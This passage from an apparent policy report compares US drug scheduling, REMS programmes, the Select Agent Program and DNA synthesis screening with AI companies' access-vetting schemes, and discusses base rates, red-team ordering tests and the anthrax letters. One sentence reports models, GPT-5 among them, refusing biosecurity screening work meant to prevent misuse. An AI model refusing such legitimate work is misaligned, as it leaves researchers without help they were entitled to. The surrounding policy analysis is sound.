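A drug's schedule determines how strictly the law controls its distribution to patients. Only businesses and professionals registered with the DEA may pass controlled drugs to one another. *Legal Authorities Under the Controlled Substances Act to Combat the Opioid Crisis* (2018), a Congressional Research Service report, calls this a "closed system". Manufacturers, importers, wholesalers, pharmacies, hospitals, researchers and prescribing doctors all need a registration, but patients don't. Each registration covers particular activities and schedules, and a company with several warehouses generally needs one for each warehouse.

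Oxycodone is in Schedule II, so a tablet prescribed after an operation passes through nearly every check in the system.

A chemical company first makes oxycodone powder. Besides its registration, it needs a manufacturing quota, which limits how much it can make that year. The DEA sets a national total for each Schedule I and II drug, based on estimated needs for medicine, research, exports and reserve stocks, and divides the total among manufacturers. For oxycodone and four other opioids, a 2018 law also requires the DEA to estimate diversion and reduce the quotas accordingly.

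Another company presses the powder into tablets. It needs a procurement quota to buy the powder and must store it securely. It records how much powder arrives and how many tablets leave, so that an inspector can check whether any is missing.

The tablet maker sells to a wholesaler, who must order Schedule II drugs on an official DEA form or an electronic version signed with a digital certificate. Both companies keep a record. The tablet maker also reports the sale to ARCOS, a DEA database that tracks these drugs from the manufacturer to the pharmacy or hospital.

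The wholesaler has to look for suspicious orders from its customers, such as orders that are unusually large, unusually frequent or substantially different from the usual pattern. If a small-town pharmacy that normally buys 5,000 oxycodone tablets a month asked for 50,000, the wholesaler would have to report the order to the DEA. It should also hold the shipment unless it can investigate and settle its doubts. This check relies on a company to question a sale that would earn it money, a weakness that became important in the opioid crisis.

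The patient's surgeon needs a state medical licence as well as a DEA registration. Since 2023, doctors have also had to complete a one-time, eight-hour training on addiction when they register or renew. The surgeon may prescribe the drug only for a legitimate medical purpose and in the usual course of practice. Many states also require the surgeon to check a prescription monitoring database, which shows the controlled drugs that pharmacies have recently dispensed to the patient. The states run these databases, so the rules vary. To send the prescription electronically, the surgeon must have passed an identity check and must sign with two-factor authentication. The AI companies have similar requirements for their approved users.

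The pharmacist shares legal responsibility for the decision and must refuse to fill a prescription they know has no legitimate purpose. The pharmacy reports the sale to the state database, usually within a day. A Schedule II prescription can't be refilled, so the patient needs a new one for any further supply. Schedule III and IV prescriptions allow up to five refills in six months.

The routine checks end when the patient leaves the pharmacy. Giving a spare tablet to a friend is illegal, but nobody counts the tablets a patient keeps at home.

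Two parts of this system, quotas and prescription databases, have no close match in the AI programmes described earlier. Quotas limit the total quantity of a drug in circulation, while Anthropic's user limits cap the number of people, each of whom can make many requests. Prescription databases let a doctor see what a patient has obtained from others, so someone who already has oxycodone from three doctors will find it harder to get more from a fourth who checks. An AI equivalent would let OpenAI see that Anthropic had closed an applicant's account for misuse. This would make it harder for people banned by one company to get access from another, but a mistaken accusation at one company could also lead others to refuse access.

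The penalties depend on whether someone has broken the rules for registered handlers or dealt in drugs outside the system. According to the Congressional Research Service, breaking the registration rules is generally not a crime, so a pharmacy that keeps poor records is more likely to face a civil fine than prosecution. Illegal production and sale can lead to long prison sentences. The DEA can also suspend or revoke a doctor's registration for conduct that makes it "inconsistent with the public interest", according to another Congressional Research Service report, *The Controlled Substances Act*. Prosecutors can treat even a registered doctor as a drug trafficker for knowingly selling prescriptions to people with no medical need.

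### Conditions on a single medicine

While a schedule applies broadly similar rules to many drugs, a risk evaluation and mitigation strategy (REMS) addresses the particular danger of one medicine, or of a group of products with the same active ingredient. In 2007, Congress gave the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) the power to require a REMS. The FDA does so when a warning on the label is not enough to keep a medicine's benefits greater than its risks. It considers how many people are likely to take the medicine, how ill they are, how much the medicine could help them, how long they will take it and how serious the side effects can be.

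The mildest REMS may require only a leaflet for patients or a letter to doctors. The strictest ones include what the law calls "elements to assure safe use", and the FDA can choose from six:

- Doctors need particular training, experience or certification to prescribe the medicine.
- Pharmacies or hospitals need certification to dispense it.
- Patients can receive it only in certain settings, such as a hospital.
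- Patients need evidence that it is safe for them to take, such as a laboratory result.
- Doctors monitor each patient during treatment.
- Each patient joins a register.

The manufacturer designs and runs the programme, and the FDA approves it. The manufacturer must report on how well the programme is working after 18 months, three years and seven years, at a minimum. The FDA can fine a company that breaks the conditions. This is fairly similar to an AI company controlling access to its own model, except that a public agency decides whether the controls are strict enough. By law, the FDA must keep the conditions in proportion to the risk and avoid unduly burdening patients, particularly those who already struggle to reach a doctor. Manufacturers still have a commercial interest in how the programmes work, and some have used them to delay generic competitors.

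**iPLEDGE.** Isotretinoin, once sold as Accutane, treats severe acne but can cause miscarriage and serious birth defects if taken during pregnancy. Its manufacturers share a programme called iPLEDGE, which started in 2006 and became a REMS in 2010.

A dermatologist must join iPLEDGE before prescribing isotretinoin. The dermatologist then enrols the patient, explains the risks and records whether the patient could become pregnant. Patients who could become pregnant must normally have two negative pregnancy tests, about a month apart, before the first prescription. They must also agree to use two forms of contraception or abstain from sex.

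Some of the steps repeat every month. The patient takes another pregnancy test and answers questions about the risks, and the dermatologist enters the result and confirms that they have discussed contraception. A certified pharmacy can then dispense the drug only with authorization from the iPLEDGE system, which requires the necessary entries to be complete. The pharmacy can supply no more than 30 days' worth, and the patient must collect it within seven days of the test. Patients who can't become pregnant skip the tests, but they still have to enrol and use a certified pharmacy.

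In November 2023 the FDA told the manufacturers to loosen several requirements to reduce the burden on patients and clinics. One change would let dermatologists accept home pregnancy tests during treatment.

A pharmacist who dispenses oxycodone has to judge whether the prescription looks genuine. With isotretinoin, the pharmacist also gets a yes or no from a system that combines information from the doctor and the patient. This makes it harder to skip a step by accident. But the system can't verify that the patient uses contraception, and it will still give permission if the doctor enters a false test result.

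iPLEDGE also treats permission as something that expires. A patient who met every condition in March has to meet the monthly ones again in April, because the fact that matters may have changed. An AI programme on the same pattern would ask a penetration tester for the client's written permission before each project. Anthropic instead asks an in-house red team to confirm that someone with authority approves every test, which is less work for both sides but gives Anthropic less evidence about any particular test.

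iPLEDGE is a limited comparison for AI because it mainly protects patients and their pregnancies. There is little reason to suspect that these patients want to hurt strangers, so the programme can rely heavily on education and honest answers. Some REMS programmes do guard against misuse, including the one for sodium oxybate, a treatment for the sleep disorder narcolepsy and a form of the party drug GHB. The prescription medicine is in Schedule III, and its REMS requires patients to enrol and get it from a certified pharmacy, in addition to the ordinary drug controls.

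### Dangerous pathogens

Millions of people take controlled medicines, so the rules have to work through ordinary clinics and pharmacies. Far fewer people need live Ebola virus, which makes it practical for the US government to check each of them by name.

The Federal Select Agent Program covers several dozen viruses, bacteria, fungi and toxins that could seriously threaten people, animals or plants. Examples include Ebola virus, the toxin ricin and the pathogens that cause anthrax, plague and foot-and-mouth disease. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) and the Department of Agriculture (USDA) run the programme together and review the list at least every two years. Congress greatly strengthened the programme after someone posted anthrax spores to journalists and politicians in 2001.

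The rules exempt small quantities of listed toxins and certain weakened strains of listed agents. A hospital laboratory that finds a listed agent in a patient's sample doesn't need to register if it reports the discovery and promptly transfers or destroys the sample.

Any other laboratory must register before it obtains a listed agent. It names a responsible official, who has the authority to enforce the rules on site, and tells the government which agents it wants, which rooms it will use and what work it plans to do. Inspectors examine its biosafety, security and emergency plans, and they can return without notice. A registration lasts up to three years and covers only the agents, rooms and activities it lists, so a university approved to study plague in one building needs further approval before growing it in another.

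**Checks on individuals.** Everyone who will have access needs a security risk assessment. They submit fingerprints and personal details to the FBI, which searches criminal, immigration and terrorism records. The law excludes several groups:

- fugitives and people with a charge or conviction for a crime that carries more than a year in prison
- people who use controlled drugs illegally
- people whom a court or other authority has committed to a mental institution
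- citizens of countries that the United States lists as sponsors of terrorism, unless they are permanent US residents
- people with a dishonourable discharge from the US armed forces

The government can also refuse someone it reasonably suspects of having links to terrorism or working for a foreign power. The CDC or USDA makes the final decision, and approval lasts up to three years.

Most of these tests depend on facts that officials can find in records. This keeps decisions consistent, but it does little to identify someone with a clean record who intends to cause harm. It can also exclude a capable scientist because of their nationality or an old conviction unrelated to biology.

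The laboratory must be approved as well as the person. A scientist who moves to another university can't work with listed agents there until the new institution's registration includes them. A laboratory needs the government's permission for each transfer of a sample to another laboratory, and the receiving laboratory must be registered for that agent. Each laboratory keeps an inventory and records who enters the areas where it stores or uses listed agents. It must report a theft, loss or accidental release immediately.

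**Tier 1** is a stricter category for the agents that pose the greatest risk of deliberate misuse and could cause mass casualties or severe economic damage. The government chooses which agents belong in it, and they include Ebola virus and the anthrax bacterium.

Since 2013, laboratories with Tier 1 agents have had to assess each person's suitability before giving them access, and to keep assessing it afterwards. They must also give staff a way to report worrying behaviour by colleagues or changes in their own circumstances. The assessments are meant to catch problems that a search of official records misses, such as a scientist becoming unstable or angry years after the FBI check. But they require supervisors to judge a colleague's state of mind, which is harder to do consistently than checking for a conviction.

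The physical controls are also stricter. The laboratory needs at least three security barriers and an intruder alarm. Guards or police must be able to respond within 15 minutes, or the barriers must be able to delay an intruder until they arrive.

The government can suspend or revoke a registration and fine both individuals and institutions. Someone who knowingly keeps a listed agent without registering can go to prison for up to five years.

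The upper tiers of Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program also check people and their equipment. OpenAI limits GPT‑6 Cyber to approved internet addresses, the closest equivalent to a locked room for a model used remotely. But Anthropic leaves background checks to the applicant's employer, whereas the FBI can search records that no private company can see.

### Checking orders for DNA

A biologist who wants to study a virus's genes no longer needs a sample of the virus. Companies make DNA to order from a sequence submitted online, so they have a chance to notice a dangerous order before the DNA exists. A benchtop synthesiser can also make shorter pieces in the customer's own laboratory.

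In synthesis screening, software compares the ordered sequence with a database of "sequences of concern", which are stretches of genetic material linked to dangerous pathogens or toxins. The seller also checks the customer's identity and whether they have a legitimate reason to order. Many sequences of concern are dual-use, so a match isn't evidence of bad intentions. When an order matches, staff usually ask what it is for and whether the customer's institution has approved the work. They can then accept the order, refuse it or report it.

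American rules on screening have changed repeatedly. *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (2026) traces them to voluntary guidance in 2010, which the industry turned into its own standards. The government revised the guidance in 2023. In April 2024 the Biden White House published a framework that required researchers with federal life-science funding to buy from sellers that followed it, according to the *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* from ASPR, the part of HHS responsible for emergency preparedness. In May 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to revise or replace the framework, which left sellers and researchers unsure what the rules would be.

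### The new US policy

The replacement came on 5 November 2026, 15 months after the deadline in the president's order. It requires researchers with federal life-science funding to buy synthetic DNA, RNA and benchtop machines from certified "Adherent Suppliers", according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, an analysis by a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological threats. The policy takes effect in phases and will be fully in force in October 2027, so most of it is not yet in effect at the end of 2026.

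The biggest change is that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) will verify the organisations that do the screening. The earlier framework relied mainly on suppliers' own statements that they complied. Under the new policy, NIST will also write the screening standards, maintain the list of sequences of concern, and test screeners and suppliers for weaknesses. HHS will publish the list of approved suppliers in coordination with the USDA, according to the CITI Program's *National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*, a guide from a provider of research training.

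Suppose a university virologist with a federal grant orders a gene from a listed virus to develop a diagnostic test. Once the policy is fully in force, the order will go roughly like this. The supplier verifies the virologist's identity and sends the sequence to a NIST-verified screener, as it must for every order of 50 or more nucleotides, the units that make up DNA. The screener finds a match and reports the order to federal authorities such as the FBI. The supplier investigates the order and, if satisfied, sends the DNA. If it still has concerns, it reports them as well. It keeps the records for at least eight years.

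A legitimate order may therefore appear in a federal report. These reports can help investigators notice a pattern across several suppliers, much as a prescription database can reveal a patient who visits several doctors. Reporting legitimate orders also means that virologists will probably appear in the reports far more often than other biologists.

Benchtop DNA synthesis machines need different rules because the person who buys one may use it for years without placing another order. New machines will have to block any job that a verified screener hasn't authorised, with limited exceptions for offline use. The requirement doesn't cover the many machines already in laboratories. The policy encourages manufacturers to buy back or exchange old machines but doesn't require it, according to *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), a Chinese news report.

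The government enforces these rules mainly through research funding. An institution that breaks them can lose its funding immediately and become ineligible for federal funds for up to five years. The government can also use the False Claims Act, a law against defrauding it. One researcher's violation can count against the whole institution, so universities have a strong reason to control what their staff buy.

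The same method of enforcement leaves a large gap, because companies, private laboratories and individuals without federal funding don't have to use an approved supplier. The Nuclear Threat Initiative expects that some suppliers that serve both federally funded and private customers may screen everyone, but suppliers that sell only to private customers have little reason to pay for screening. Drug wholesalers have no such choice, because the Controlled Substances Act applies to every sale.

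The policy may also be fragile because a future president can change it and NIST has to do its part only if funding is available. According to 王, Drew Endy, a bioengineer at Stanford, welcomed the move from voluntary to verified screening but told reporters that NIST had a great deal to do in a short time without guaranteed funding.

Closing the gap for private customers would take an act of Congress. Two bipartisan bills, S. 3741 in the Senate and H.R. 10197 in the House, had not become law when the policy came out. In June the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI joined American DNA manufacturers in an open letter asking for mandatory screening (Foundation for American Innovation, *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping*, 2026). The manufacturers have a commercial reason to support a law, since those that already screen compete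 with others that avoid the cost. The AI companies would benefit too, because screening makes it harder to turn a harmful answer from one of their models into a real pathogen.

California has considered its own bill, AB 1864. An opinion article in The Scientist, *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System*, credits California for acting but argues that different rules in each state would be hard to administer and easy to avoid.

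### Britain and the European Union

Britain relies on guidance from DSIT, the science ministry of the time. *UK screening guidance on synthetic nucleic acids for users and providers* (2024) sets out what the government expects of people who make, sell, use or pass on synthetic DNA, including those who make it on benchtop machines. The guidance doesn't create a legal duty to screen.

In July 2026 the UK government said it would decide within a year whether to turn the guidance into law. It had surveyed companies and researchers on how far they had adopted the guidance, according to its annual progress report, *UK Biological Security Strategy* (2026). A new prime minister took office soon afterwards. By August ministers were considering an amendment to existing laws that would require sellers to verify that their customers were legitimate and report worrying requests to the authorities, according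 to The Star's *UK plans safeguards to stop terrorists using AI for bioweapons* (2026), which cited unnamed officials and others familiar with the plans.

In December 2025 the European Commission proposed a Biotech Act with binding rules, partly because screening rules differed among member states and some had none. The act would impose screening and reporting duties on sellers of certain high-risk products and cover benchtop machines, according to *EU Biotech Act* by the law firm White & Case. An advisory group would watch for new risks, including those from AI models used in biology.

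EU governments agreed a negotiating position in June 2026, but only on a companion directive on matters such as genetically modified microorganisms and the processing of organs, according to The Brussels Times' *EU nations adopt stance on biotech law overhaul* (2026). The screening rules are in the main regulation, and full negotiations on it had not started when another law firm, Arthur Cox, reviewed the proposals in *Bridging the gap*.

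DNA is easy to ship abroad, so a strict rule in one country may send customers to suppliers in another. Large markets can reduce this problem by setting conditions for anyone who sells there. Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, argues that American requirements could spread screening around the world this way without a treaty. That seems more likely if Congress extends the requirements to the whole US market, because a foreign supplier can currently avoid them by giving up only its federally funded American customers.

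### The four systems and the AI programmes compared

Access can depend on a person, a place or a transaction. A doctor's DEA registration depends mainly on the doctor's identity and qualifications. A pathogen laboratory's registration is tied to particular rooms. Permission to collect isotretinoin covers one month's supply. Most of the systems combine these, so someone using a stolen identity or a dishonest colleague has to get past more than one kind of check.

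The AI programmes approve a person or organisation and then use classifiers to check individual requests. This resembles DNA screening, in which software still checks a known customer's order. The largest difference is in the penalties. An AI company can close an account, but it can't fine anyone or send them to prison, and a user who breaks the rules without breaking the law may lose only their access.

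| System | Who decides | What they check | What they record | Penalties | What access attaches to |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Controlled Substances Act | The DEA registers handlers; doctors and pharmacists decide on individual patients | Licences, security, medical need and unusual orders | Stocks, sales between companies and prescriptions | Fines, loss of registration, prison | The handler and the place, then each prescription |
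| REMS, with iPLEDGE as the example | The FDA sets conditions; the manufacturers run the programme | Certification of doctors and pharmacies, patients' enrolment and pregnancy tests | Enrolment, test results, counselling and permission to dispense | Fines for manufacturers; doctors and pharmacies can lose certification | The doctor, pharmacy and patient, then each monthly supply |
| Federal Select Agent Program | The CDC and USDA, with risk assessments by the FBI | Laboratory safety and security, and each person's background | Inventories, entry to laboratories, transfers and losses | Fines, loss of registration, prison | The person, the place and the agent together |
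| US DNA synthesis screening, once fully in force | Suppliers decide on orders; NIST verifies screeners | The sequence and the customer | Orders, screening results and contact with customers, for at least eight years | Loss of federal funding; action under the False Claims Act | Mainly the transaction |
| AI access programmes | The company, with US government involvement in Anthropic's top tier | Identity, type of work and account security; classifiers also check requests | Applications and, unless the customer has an exemption, data on use | Narrower access or none | The person or organisation, with checks on each request |

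## How reliably can a gatekeeper tell a legitimate user from a dangerous one?

Very few applicants for a restricted capability are likely to be dangerous, so even with a good check, most of the people a gatekeeper refuses will be harmless. Suppose 100,000 people apply, 10 of them are malicious, and the check stops 90% of the malicious applicants but wrongly refuses 5% of the rest. The gatekeeper refuses nine malicious applicants and about 5,000 legitimate ones, so fewer than 0.2% of the people it refuses are dangerous. It admits one malicious applicant and about 95,000 legitimate ones.

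Statisticians call this the base-rate problem. The check in the example still does some good, because it reduces the share of malicious people from one in 10,000 applicants to about one in 95,000 approved users. But a refusal gives us little reason to think that the person refused is malicious.

The table shows what happens to the same 100,000 applications when the numbers change.

| Malicious applicants | Share of them stopped | Legitimate applicants wrongly refused | Malicious users admitted | Legitimate users refused | Malicious share of refusals |
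|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90% | 5% | 1 | 5,000 | 0.2% |
| 10 | 99% | 5% | 0.1 on average | 5,000 | 0.2% |
| 10 | 90% | 1% | 1 | 1,000 | 0.9% |
| 10 | 90% | 0.1% | 1 | 100 | 8% |
| 100 | 90% | 5% | 10 | 5,000 | 1.8% |

Stopping 99% of malicious applicants would cut the number approved tenfold, but 5,000 legitimate people would still be refused. Cutting wrongful refusals to 0.1% would help nearly all of those people, but the same malicious user would still get in. The more valuable improvement depends on the capability. A gatekeeper might accept many wrongful refusals to keep out a single user who could start an epidemic. If attackers already have similar tools, turning away thousands of defenders may do more harm than approving an attacker.

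A gatekeeper can also ask for more evidence before refusing anyone. Suppose a reviewer rechecks everyone who fails the first check, and clears 90% of the legitimate applicants but also 10% of the malicious ones. False refusals fall from 5,000 to 500, while the average number of malicious users admitted rises from 1 to 1.9.

Repeat applications weaken the check. Anthropic lets rejected applicants try again after seven days. If a malicious applicant had an independent 10% chance of being approved each time, five attempts would give them a 41% chance of getting in. In practice the attempts aren't independent, because a gatekeeper that keeps records can recognise someone it has refused before, while the applicant may learn what to change.

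All these numbers are invented, and real ones are hard to get. A gatekeeper may never discover that it approved a malicious user, and it almost never learns what the people it refused would have done.

### Identity, affiliation and intent

A gatekeeper can try to find out who an applicant is, whether they belong to the organisation they name, and what they intend to do. An applicant can be honest about their name and employer and still plan to cause harm.

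DNA suppliers have had to put these questions on their order forms. *Implementing emerging customer screening standards for nucleic acid synthesis* (Carter, Boldrini and Alexanian, 2026) compares four sets of guidance issued in 2024. Under all four, suppliers should verify every customer's identity. When an order contains a sequence of concern, they should also check that the customer is a legitimate researcher with a legitimate use for that sequence.

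**Identity** is the easiest to check because governments and banks already keep records of it. A supplier can ask for an official document, make a video call or pay a commercial identity service. Watchlists are of limited help because most countries have no sanctions list of their own and innocent people often share a name with someone on a list. Email addresses can also mislead. Suppliers told Carter and colleagues that researchers in parts of sub-Saharan Africa often use personal accounts even when they work at well-established universities.

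A gatekeeper can check a user's **affiliation** against staff pages, publications and grants. The International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), a Geneva nonprofit that designs screening forms, at first wanted every established institution to provide a sign-off from its own approval process. It then learned that some highly reputable laboratories have no such process, so its form now accepts other evidence.

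**Intent** is much harder to check. Suppliers usually ask for a written description of the planned work, and customers often write only "research purposes". A longer answer may not help, because a reviewer who is an expert on one pathogen may know little about the legitimate uses of another. IBBIS lets suppliers rely instead on the approval of the customer's biosafety officer. This is sensible, but it means the supplier checks the customer's affiliation rather than their intent. The officer knows the project better than the supplier does, but can't be sure what the scientist intends either.

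Even the easier checks produce errors. Acelas, Palya and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating AI-assisted customer verification for synthetic nucleic acid screening*, built 41 customer profiles from real researchers and paired each with a simulated order for a sequence of concern. Two human experts and five AI models checked each customer's affiliation, type of institution, email domain and any sanctions. The experts were right on these four checks 89.0% of the time and the best AI set-up 90.2%, a difference that could easily be chance. The experts and models also looked for past work related to the order. Manual screening cost about $14 per customer, and the best AI set-up cost $1.18, including a human review of its report.

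About one verdict in ten was wrong or missing, on facts that were mostly in public records. A supplier that has doubts will normally ask more questions first, so this doesn't mean that one customer in ten would be refused. But every customer in the test had publications, patents or similar public evidence of their work. Students, technicians and staff at secretive start-ups would be harder to verify. The test also didn't measure whether anyone could detect a customer lying about their purpose.

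In a separate small test with a fabricated customer, all ten AI set-ups detected most of the warning signs, but eight still accepted the customer's employer as genuine. All the models predated November 2025, and newer ones may do better. Acelas and colleagues had to exclude several other models, including OpenAI's GPT‑5, because they often refused on biosecurity grounds to do the screening, even though the users were trying to prevent misuse.

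### What happened when researchers posed as customers

The largest test of identity checks comes from the business of setting up companies. A shell company does no real business but can hold money and property. If the agent who sets it up never identifies the owner, police may be unable to find out who controls it. International anti-money-laundering standards therefore require a way to trace every company to its real owner.

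In a project called Global Shell Games, researchers posed as consultants and emailed agents who set up companies, asking what a company would cost and which identity documents they would need. *Does Changing the Rules Change Behaviour* (Findley, Gullo and colleagues, 2022) describes two rounds of the experiment. In 2010–11, the researchers made 7,146 approaches to nearly 3,800 agents in more than 170 jurisdictions. About 60% of the approaches got no reply. Of the agents who replied, 22% were willing to set up a company without any identification, so a customer would have had to contact about 11 agents, on average, to find a willing one.

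The researchers randomly assigned different customer profiles to the agents. According to the original report, *Global Shell Games*, they impersonated would-be money launderers, corrupt officials and terrorist financiers, among others. Overall, the agents barely distinguished between these customers and an ordinary consultant, though a sensible agent would have asked more of the riskier ones. *Results from the First International Field Experiment on Corporate Transparency* (Findley, Nielson and Sharman, 2014), a summary of the first round, reports that offering to pay extra made agents less likely to follow the rules. Signs of corruption reduced both the number of replies and compliance. Mentioning international law had no significant effect.

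Wealthy countries that had helped write the rules did worse than the tax havens they criticised. To get a company without showing identification, a customer would have needed to approach more than 25 agents in tax havens, compared with about 10 in the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. Most American agents didn't reply, but of the 660 who did, 274 offered a company without requiring identification.

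The researchers repeated the experiment in 2020–21 with about 5,400 approaches, of which 10% produced an offer without identification, up from 8.7%. The two rounds used different pools of agents, so this small rise may mean nothing, but there was no sign that a decade of stricter rules had helped. Findley and colleagues suggest that one reason may be the popularity of public ownership registers that don't ask for proof. Britain's register, for example, included an entry with an obviously false name and address.

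Many of these agents never asked for a passport, which is the easiest part of verification, so better document-checking software wouldn't have helped. Asking could lose them a sale and gained them little. AI companies routinely ask individual applicants for identification, so we can probably learn little about them from the 22% figure. The agents' indifference to risk is more worrying, because a reviewer with a long queue may show it too, checking that every document is present but not whether the application makes sense.

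**DNA suppliers.** In late 2023, researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) tested 38 DNA suppliers, with the FBI's approval, by ordering DNA belonging to the 1918 influenza virus, which killed more than 50 million people. The customer used a pseudonym, had no connection with influenza research and falsely claimed to work for an organisation that does no laboratory experiments. Thirty-six of the suppliers shipped the DNA, the biologist who led the work told a US Senate committee (Esvelt (2024), *Safety, Security, and Independent Oversight of Research in the Life Sciences*).

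Esvelt wrote in *It shouldn’t be easy to buy synthetic DNA fragments* that some suppliers shipped the fragments even though they check orders for hazardous sequences.

Calling the supposed employer could have exposed the false affiliation, and checking what the employer does would have raised the question of why it needed DNA at all. But the result doesn't show exactly where the checks failed. Some suppliers may have missed the sequence and so never looked closely at the customer, while others may have noticed it and accepted the customer's story. Better software would help the first group, but the second would need to investigate customers more thoroughly.

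The suppliers' trade group, the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, had already asked Congress to regulate the industry. Esvelt told the senators that the consortium's members don't want to sell harmful DNA to unauthorised people, but that nobody tells them which researchers and projects are legitimate. This is a fair defence against the charge that suppliers should have judged the customer's intent, though it is less convincing when the customer's name and job are both false.

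Newer tests also suggest that DNA screening is unreliable, though outsiders can't check most of the results. *How to Secure the DNA Supply Chain* (2026), from the US think tank IFP, cites a 2025 study in which many suppliers shipped potentially dangerous sequences without adequate screening. Experts fiercely disputed the study's methods. The report's authors took part in one unpublished test and reviewed the evidence from two others, carried out in 2023 and 2024. They say these confirm that screening across the industry is inadequate, and that some suppliers that claim to screen do it poorly. The results remain private to avoid showing criminals the weaknesses. The authors work for Sentinel Bio, which funds screening projects, so they have some interest in drawing attention to the problem. In one case they describe more openly, they had a short fragment of the Ebola virus genome delivered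 to a shared office, and the supplier asked no questions.

IFP wants 90% of suppliers to identify sequences of concern correctly in realistic tests by 2030. The calculation at the start of this section assumed a check that already stops 90% of malicious applicants, but the MIT results suggest that this figure was too high. The testing of suppliers under the new US policy should eventually give more accurate figures.

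### The anthrax letters

Better checks on names and employers would not stop someone who really works in the right laboratory. In September and October 2001, someone posted anthrax spores to news organisations and two US senators. The letters killed five people and sickened 17.

The FBI concluded that Bruce Ivins had sent the 2001 anthrax letters. Ivins was a microbiologist who had worked for about two decades at the US Army's infectious disease laboratory at Fort Detrick, Maryland, where he helped develop anthrax vaccines. Early in the investigation, he helped the FBI examine the spores. He killed himself in July 2008 while prosecutors were preparing charges, so no court tested the evidence. The Justice Department closed the case in 2010, stating that he had acted alone.

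Investigators traced the spores to a flask that Ivins looked after by matching rare mutations found in both. Entry records also showed that he had spent unusually long hours in the laboratory at night shortly before the letters were sent, and the FBI said he couldn't convincingly explain why. Investigators said they had ruled out the other people with access to material from the flask.

In 2011 a committee of the National Academies, which advise the US government on science, published a review of the FBI's scientific methods. It found that the genetic evidence was consistent with the spores coming from Ivins's flask, but that the science alone could not establish their origin, partly because similar mutations might have arisen separately elsewhere. The committee did not assess the rest of the evidence or decide whether Ivins was guilty. The letters were probably an insider attack, which makes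 them useful for thinking about vetting, but the case against Ivins remains unproven.

If the FBI was right that Bruce Ivins mailed the anthrax letters of 2001, checks on identity and affiliation could not have stopped him, because he was who he claimed to be and needed anthrax for his job. The criminal record checks that became compulsory after the attacks would probably also have cleared him, since he had no conviction.

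Looking into his mental health might have helped. A panel of psychiatrists and other experts reviewed his medical records after his death and reported in 2011 that he had a long history of disturbing behaviour. It concluded that he should have lost his access because of this history, and that the army could have discovered it by following its own rules. Since 2013, laboratories with Tier 1 pathogens have carried out continuing suitability assessments to try to notice such problems.

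But the panel knew whom it was looking for, while a supervisor assessing hundreds of scientists doesn't know which of them, if any, is dangerous. Most people who have had psychiatric treatment never hurt anyone. A rule strict enough to exclude Ivins could also exclude many harmless colleagues and make others afraid to seek help.

The investigation shows how easily suspicion can fall on the wrong person. Many innocent people had the same kind of expertise and laboratory connection as the culprit. The FBI spent years pursuing Steven Hatfill, another scientist who had worked at Fort Detrick, before it focused on Ivins. The government later cleared Hatfill and agreed to a settlement worth about $5.8 million.

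### "Know Your Scientist"

An AI company knows far less about a biologist than their colleagues do. *Know Your Scientist* (Feldman, Feldman and Anton, 2026) proposes that companies hosting biological AI tools let research institutions do much of the vetting, under a plan based on banks' rules against money laundering. The plan's three "tiers" are layers of checking that apply to each user, unlike the access tiers that Anthropic and OpenAI sell.

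- **Tier I: the institution vouches for the user.** A researcher applies through their university, company or hospital, which confirms their identity and role and approves the planned use. The AI company decides which institutions to trust and sets stricter standards for more dangerous models. It also refuses people on government sanctions lists or with convictions for biological weapons offences. An independent researcher needs an institution to sponsor them.
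- **Tier II: software screens what the model produces.** It compares new designs with known pathogens and harmful functions. If a design looks worrying, a reviewer compares it with the user's stated project.
- **Tier III: the company watches for patterns over time.** Repeated warnings or unusual use can trigger a review, but a person must decide whether to suspend the user.

Feldman and colleagues illustrate the second layer with two users whose designs resemble parts of a virus. The software detects much the same thing in both cases, and only the context differs. One user is developing an influenza vaccine, so the resemblance makes sense and the work continues. The other has said they are studying mitochondria, the parts of a cell that supply its energy, so their work gets a closer review.

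One argument for vetting users rather than inspecting content is that nobody can yet reliably predict what a new protein will do. Comparing sequences can identify a known pathogen, but a new design may not resemble anything in the database. An institution, however, can find out who a user is and hold them responsible. Most biological designs are also useless without laboratory work, so the people who need these tools generally belong to an institution or work with one already.

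This is a good argument against relying only on content filters, but a person's intentions can be as hard to predict as a protein's function. The second layer also inspects content, and it works better when it can compare that content with a declared purpose. The proposal therefore makes a stronger case for combining the two checks than for choosing one over the other.

The comparison with banking is weaker than Feldman and colleagues suggest. They call the financial system's approach "a proven model" and point out that payments flow on a huge scale despite the checks. This shows customers can tolerate the checks, but not that the checks catch criminals. Global Shell Games tested one part of the same system and found it often failed. Findley and colleagues also quote David Lewis, then executive secretary of the international body that sets the rules, who said in 2019 that banks' preventive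 measures had "a 100% failure rate" because they had become a box-ticking exercise.

Relying on institutions to vouch for users would have worked well against the MIT test's fictitious customer, since no employer would have vouched for them, but it would have done little about Ivins, whose employer trusted him. Feldman and colleagues acknowledge that someone with a genuine job could misuse a tool slowly and carefully, and that a government could set up a front institution. They expect the system to work best against people acting alone. The system also can't control open-weight models.

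Institutions have their own interests too. A university wants its scientists to have the best tools, and most of the harm from misuse would fall on other people. Feldman and colleagues propose giving universities a reason to vet people properly by letting AI companies cut off a whole institution and share lists of those they have banned. But this could also tempt universities to hide an incident, because reporting one dishonest researcher might end access for hundreds of honest colleagues. A lighter penalty for institutions that report problems quickly would reduce that temptation.

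Institutions also differ in how well they can vet people, as IBBIS found when it tried to require formal approval. A university with a biosafety committee and a compliance office can answer an AI company's questions more easily than a small public health laboratory, even if the laboratory's staff are just as trustworthy. Independent researchers have to find a sponsor willing to take a risk on them.

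### Monitoring after approval

An insider has already passed the entrance checks, so the gatekeeper needs to notice what they do afterwards. Door logs can record who entered a laboratory and how long they stayed. In Ivins's case the logs showed late nights at work but not what he did there. Inventories are limited too, because someone can take too little bacteria for anyone to notice the loss and still grow more from it.

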